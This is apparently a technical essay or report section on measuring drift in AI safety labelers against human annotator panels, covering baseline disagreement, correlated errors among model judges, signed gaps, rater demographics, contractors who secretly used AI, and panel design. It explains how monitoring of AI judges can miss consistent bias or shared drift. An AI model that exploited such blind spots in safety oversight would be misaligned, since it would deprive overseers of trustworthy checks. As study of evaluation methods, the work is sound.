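If models improve while the raters' idea of harm widens, measured harm will fall more slowly than actual harm, or may not fall at all. GPT's ratings fit this pattern, with fewer severe ratings and many more mild ones. But the second panel also rated answers from Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni, so it still saw plenty of clear cases of harm. Severe ratings fell only from 18 percent of the total in the first phase to 14 percent in the second, whereas in the experiment they fell from a third to 4 percent. A widening idea of harm therefore probably explains little of GPT's rise.

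The risk is greater for a developer whose panels rate only its own improving model. New raters wouldn't necessarily help, because people who have never seen the older answers may base their idea of harm on the mild ones in front of them. If the developer then trains its labeler on their labels, the next model will be milder still and the next panel may be stricter again. Each round of labeling could therefore add bias in the same direction, although none of these experiments tested that.

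Model judges might move in the opposite direction. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. In a test where that category was again rare, the network recognized only 61 percent of its members but nearly all of the common category's. A labeler that learned from few harmful examples could start to miss borderline harm while people were flagging more of it, and both changes would widen the signed gap. A network this small is weak evidence about large language models, which learn from far more than a short sequence of labels.

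Trend scoring can reveal a widening standard if the old answers are mixed in with the new ones. If raters scored the old answers in a separate session, they would see a different mix, and their ratings of old and new answers would no longer be comparable. The old sample should contain many borderline answers, since those are the ones the students changed their minds about. Giving every panel the same share of clearly harmful answers may also help keep the standard steady, because raters would continue to see what serious harm looks like.

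## Comparing existing safety labels with new human annotators

A new panel will disagree with a labeler on some items even if the labeler hasn't drifted, because people and models never fully agree on what counts as harmful. Four studies from 2026 suggest how large this baseline disagreement can be.

### How much labels differ before any drift

WildGuardMix is a large collection of prompts for training safety classifiers, with labels made largely by machine. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six university students relabel 1,275 of the prompts without seeing the original labels. The students wrote one sentence about what the user wanted, then rated the prompt on a four-point scale, which the researchers reduced to safe or harmful. The new label matched the original for 72.5 percent of the prompts. Another 15.2 percent changed from safe to harmful,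 and 12.3 percent from harmful to safe.

The researchers deliberately chose hard prompts. They trained a group of small classifiers on a tenth of the collection and kept only prompts that the classifiers gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of being harmful. The whole collection contains many more clear cases, so relabeling all of it would probably change far fewer than 27.5 percent of the labels.

The students also disagreed with one another. On prompts that several of them labeled, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If about half the prompts are harmful, two people would agree by chance 50 percent of the time, so

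raw agreement = 0.50 + 0.55 × (1 − 0.50) ≈ 78%

Two students would therefore differ on about 22 percent of the prompts. Most of the 27.5 percent could be ordinary disagreement between any two readers rather than errors in the old labels.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) compares how GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three Qwen models labeled answers about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the answers, even pairs from the same family. The researchers estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if other people relabeled BeaverTails, but this is a guess because it applies the models' disagreement rate to human annotators.

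Disagreement on this scale makes it harder to measure drift after switching to an unrelated labeler. If 4 percent of labels flip, the smallest shift that an anchor set of 1,000 items can reliably detect is 1.8 percentage points. If 15 percent flip, it is 3.4 points.

The written definition of a harm can affect labels more than the choice of model. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had GPT-5.4 label 392 HarmBench conversations under six definitions of each type of harm. Four of the definitions came from published policies, including OpenAI's and Meta's. For hate speech, the choice of definition changed at most 2 percent of the labels. For non-violent crime, which can include acts from copyright infringement to making drugs, the labels differed on 21 to 59 percent of the conversations, depending on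 which two definitions were compared.

Berlin and Swanda's remedy is a much longer definition. Their harassment document has over 300 lines, with rulings on cases such as criticism of a coworker or a public figure. Replacing a short definition with the long one reduced how often GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent, from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations.

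### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Berlin and Swanda also gave the long definitions to human annotators. The table shows how often three people, or three models from different companies, failed to reach a unanimous verdict on whether the user intended harm:

| Category | Three people, per 1,000 | Three models, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
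| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The models were unanimous more often in every category. But the sample had only 392 conversations, and the differences for harassment and hate speech amount to about two and four conversations, respectively. Only the difference for non-violent crime, about 85 conversations, is large. The researchers had also rewritten the definitions wherever leading models interpreted them differently, which favored agreement among models.

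Models also gave more uniform ratings than people in *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages, then identified 1,580 pairs of characteristics that the models tended to link, such as being a woman and having an administrative job. In an online study, 247 people in the UK rated whether such links reinforce harmful stereotypes, on a scale from 1 to 5, with about eight people rating each link. The 23 models rated the same links. For a typical link, the standard deviation of the ratings was 0.61 among models and 1.00 among people.

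The smaller spread doesn't make the models more accurate. Google's models were more lenient than people, and most of OpenAI's were harsher than other models. But after Le Jeune and colleagues adjusted for each model's average harshness, models from American, European and Chinese companies tended to overrate and underrate the same topics. Averaging their ratings would reduce the differences in harshness but keep the shared errors.

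Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges make the same mistake. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two labelers each miss 10 percent of harmful answers. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1 percent of them. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, that share would rise to 4.2 percent, and with a correlation of 0.26 it would be 3.3 percent.

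Gorbett and colleagues used the internal activity of 15 open models to judge factual claims, and measured the average correlations within and between model families. Pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method of reading the activity, the share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

Adding more judges doesn't help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the number of independent votes they were worth was

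9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. When all nine models agreed, their answer matched the majority of 100 people only 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

None of these correlations come from harm labels, but high correlations also appear in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although there is no publicly stated link between them.

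Related models in a labeling loop may drift in the same direction, and comparing them with each other can miss this. If two labelers learned from the same earlier labeler and both stop flagging the same 30 answers out of 1,000, they will agree as often as before, even though both have become 3 percentage points more lenient.

### A disagreement rate that hides a four-point shift

Comparing a labeler with people can miss a shift too, if the comparison only counts disagreements. Suppose a new labeler changes 40 contested items in a set of 1,000 from harmful to harmless. People side with the old label on 20 of them and with the new label on the other 20. The old labeler was wrong by human standards on one group of 20, and the new labeler is wrong on the other. The rest of the figures in this example are invented:

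| | Old labeler | New labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Items the labeler marks harmful | 32% | 28% |
| Items people mark harmful | 30% | 30% |
| Disagreement rate | 15% | 15% |
| Signed gap | +2 points | −2 points |

The harmful rate has fallen by 4 points, but the disagreement rate hasn't changed. Even the size of the gap is the same, so a report that left out the sign would miss the shift as well. The two measures combine the same errors differently:

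disagreement rate = wrongly flagged + missed

signed gap = wrongly flagged − missed

Measured against the students' labels, the old labels in the WildGuardMix study wrongly flagged 12.3 percent of the prompts and missed 15.2 percent. The two sets of labels disagreed on 27.5 percent of the prompts, but the signed gap is only −2.9 points. With 1,275 prompts, the standard error of the gap is about 1.5 points, so the gap is only just distinguishable from zero.

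Low disagreement can also hide a consistent bias. With the long definitions, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on only about 2 to 7 of every 1,000 ChatGPT conversations, depending on the category and on whether they were judging intent or content. But when they disagreed on whether a conversation contained either, GPT-5.4 Nano was stricter 93 percent of the time.

#### Results by topic

As with anchor sets, opposite gaps on different topics can cancel out in the average. In StereoTales, the models' ratings averaged 0.11 points below the human ratings. They were 0.13 to 0.31 points lower for stereotypes about nine characteristics, including age, religion, income and immigration status, but 0.12 to 0.15 points higher for two characteristics related to gender.

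Detecting gaps this small takes many items per topic. With eight raters and a standard deviation of 1.00, the average human rating of a single link has a standard error of about 0.35, which is larger than any of these gaps.

The mix of prompts also affects how many labels change overall. In WildGuardMix, the labels of 18.7 percent of the adversarial prompts, which disguise what the user wants, changed from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0 percent of the others. About 70 percent of the re-labeled prompts were adversarial. If only 30 percent were, the overall share changing from safe to harmful would drop from 15.2 to 10.5 percent, even with the same labeler and students.

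#### Results by rater group

Oesterling and colleagues looked for differences between groups of raters in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations. They trained a simple set of rules to imitate each group's labels, then compared the rules. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. College-educated raters objected to this, while raters with less education considered it safe.

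These are individual examples, and the researchers caution against treating group membership as the cause. The rules can only add reasons to call something unsafe, so they can't describe what makes a group more lenient.

A change in the panel's makeup can look like drift. Suppose younger raters mark 34 percent of answers harmful and older raters 26 percent. A panel with equal numbers of both gives 30 percent, but one with 60 percent younger raters gives 30.8 percent. That 0.8-point increase is larger than a half-point bias. Weighting the two groups equally in every round would remove it.

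Separate signed gaps for each group are also useful. If the labeler's rate rises from 30 to 32 percent, it moves closer to the younger raters' rate and further from the older raters' rate.

### Who is right when people and models differ

Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which the human majority and the model majority disagreed about intent. They found two systematic human errors. Some annotators chose one category per conversation when several applied, for example marking a case as financial harm but not as non-violent crime. Annotators also reacted to alarming words without applying the full definition, so they flagged political criticism of public figures and death threats with no identifiable target.

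The first error makes people miss harm and the second makes them overestimate it, so the two would partly cancel in a signed gap.

The researchers' explanation is that nobody can keep hundreds of lines of rules in mind, whereas a model reads the full document for every conversation. That is plausible, but the comparison wasn't quite equal because the models judged one category at a time, while the annotators had to consider all the categories. Giving people one category at a time might prevent much of the first error. The researchers also measured correctness against their own document, so the finding shows that the models followed it more closely, not that they had better judgment about harm.

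Other researchers see disagreement as information. In 2022, Röttger and colleagues distinguished *prescriptive* labeling, in which annotators apply one specified view, from *descriptive* labeling, in which they give their own. Berlin and Swanda's work is prescriptive, so they treat remaining disagreements as gaps in the definition. In descriptive labeling, a 60–40 split is a finding, and replacing it with the majority label discards the views of 40 percent of the annotators.

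DICES contains evidence for both views. Some annotators mistakenly rated the whole conversation when the instructions were to rate only the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions could prevent this. Others called a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting to the user's message. The expert labels count such replies as safe, but the instructions didn't specify how to rate this case, so neither side had misread them. Most demographic groups also rated as unsafe some conversations that the overall majority called safe.

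Choosing a panel involves a similar judgment. Le Jeune and colleagues recruited in one country because people from different cultures might give opposite ratings that largely cancel out when averaged. Their panel was about 90 percent white, and they describe its ratings as a reference point, not as moral truth. Another panel might well produce a different list of topics that the models underrate.

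A drift study needs trained annotators who know the written policy, and a review of disputed cases, to check whether a labeler still follows that policy, but it needs annotators who use their own judgment to check whether the labels have moved away from what people consider harmful. Switching panel types between rounds would create a large apparent shift.

### Annotators who use AI

A human panel is an independent check only if its members do the labeling themselves. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that several contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. According to *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026), they had used it on evaluation tasks, although internal rules prohibit tools such as ChatGPT and Grammarly.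 The firings show that this happens among a leading laboratory's contractors, but not how often.

Estimates of how many online survey participants use AI vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two recruitment platforms in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use if participants copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted text for every written answer, or admitted using AI. On Prolific, 8 percent of participants met at least one of these criteria, compared with 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk. When the researchers asked Prolific participants not to use AI, they detected no AI use, but each group had only 50 people, so the difference was four people. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29 percent of the participants then gave unrelated or one-word answers.

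Researchers who collect written answers also sometimes receive answers written by AI. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers with experience of such studies, and 44 had seen AI-written answers. Six of the 44 had kept these answers in their data without any special treatment.

Most of this evidence concerns written answers, whereas harm labels usually take only a click. The participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI also answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from the others. But they did worse on a reading question that chatbots answer easily, so careless clicking may explain the difference.

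If some annotators copy their labels from a model that agrees with the labeler, the measured gap shrinks:

measured gap = (1 − share of copied labels) × true gap

Suppose the true gap between the AI labels and human judgment grows from 4 to 5 points, while the share of labels that annotators copy from the same AI rises from 10 to 28 percent. The measured gap is 3.6 points both times, so the panel shows no drift. If annotators use a different model, its bias enters the labels that are treated as the human standard.

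Several precautions can help keep AI-generated answers out of the new human labels. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), which collected human labels for posts about well-being, prohibited AI use, blocked known browser agents and flagged participants who copied the posts. It also included three attention checks in every set of 30 posts and excluded anyone who failed two. Chatbots can pass most such checks, so Xu and Malkin suggest open-ended questions. When they asked whom participants would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with 1 of 153 others.

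None of these methods would detect someone who reads a post aloud to a chatbot on a phone. Excluding annotators who agree with the labeler too often would be a mistake, since it would also remove people who honestly agree and make the gap look larger than it is. Supervised sessions are probably the safest option for a small panel.

### Designing a sound panel

The panel should label a random sample of current material. If clear harm is rare, the team can include more suspected cases, as long as it corrects for the oversampling afterward. Berlin and Swanda sampled 200 suspected cases and 1,000 probable negatives per category from real conversations, then weighted the results to match how common each group was.

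The current labeler and a saved copy of the round-zero labeler should score the same items. Human labels are most informative where the two differ, because they show whether the new labeler has moved toward or away from human judgment. The team could send annotators every item whose label changed, mixed with enough randomly chosen items that they can't tell which are in dispute. The changed items would be overrepresented in this sample, so they would need lower weights in any estimate for the full dataset.

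Annotators should not see the labelers' verdicts, one another's labels or which model wrote an answer. The team should assign items to annotators at random and vary the order. Ferrao and colleagues hid the old labels but gave each student annotator prompts from a different part of the classifiers' probability range, in the original order. If one student marked more prompts harmful than another, that student may have been stricter or may have received more harmful prompts.

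Each panel should also re-label some old items, mixed in with the new ones, as in trend scoring. Showing each annotator a few items twice would measure how consistent that person is.

Several people should label each item, and the team should store every rating. Suppose 45 percent of people consider a certain kind of answer harmful in one round and 35 percent do in the next. The majority label is "harmless" both times, but the average rating shows the change. With individual ratings, the team can also compare groups later or remove the ratings of an annotator who turns out to have used AI.

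Studies should also report the items that people decline to label. Ferrao and colleagues removed 11.4 percent of their annotations, mainly because students had marked the prompt as nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous, or had chosen to skip it. A rise in the share of removed items from round to round could hide a small drift.

A panel with 2,000 new items, 500 old ones and five annotators per item would need 12,500 labels. Ferrao and colleagues' students took a median of 57 seconds per prompt, including the sentence about the user's intent. At that speed, the labeling would take about 200 hours, or four hours each for 50 people.
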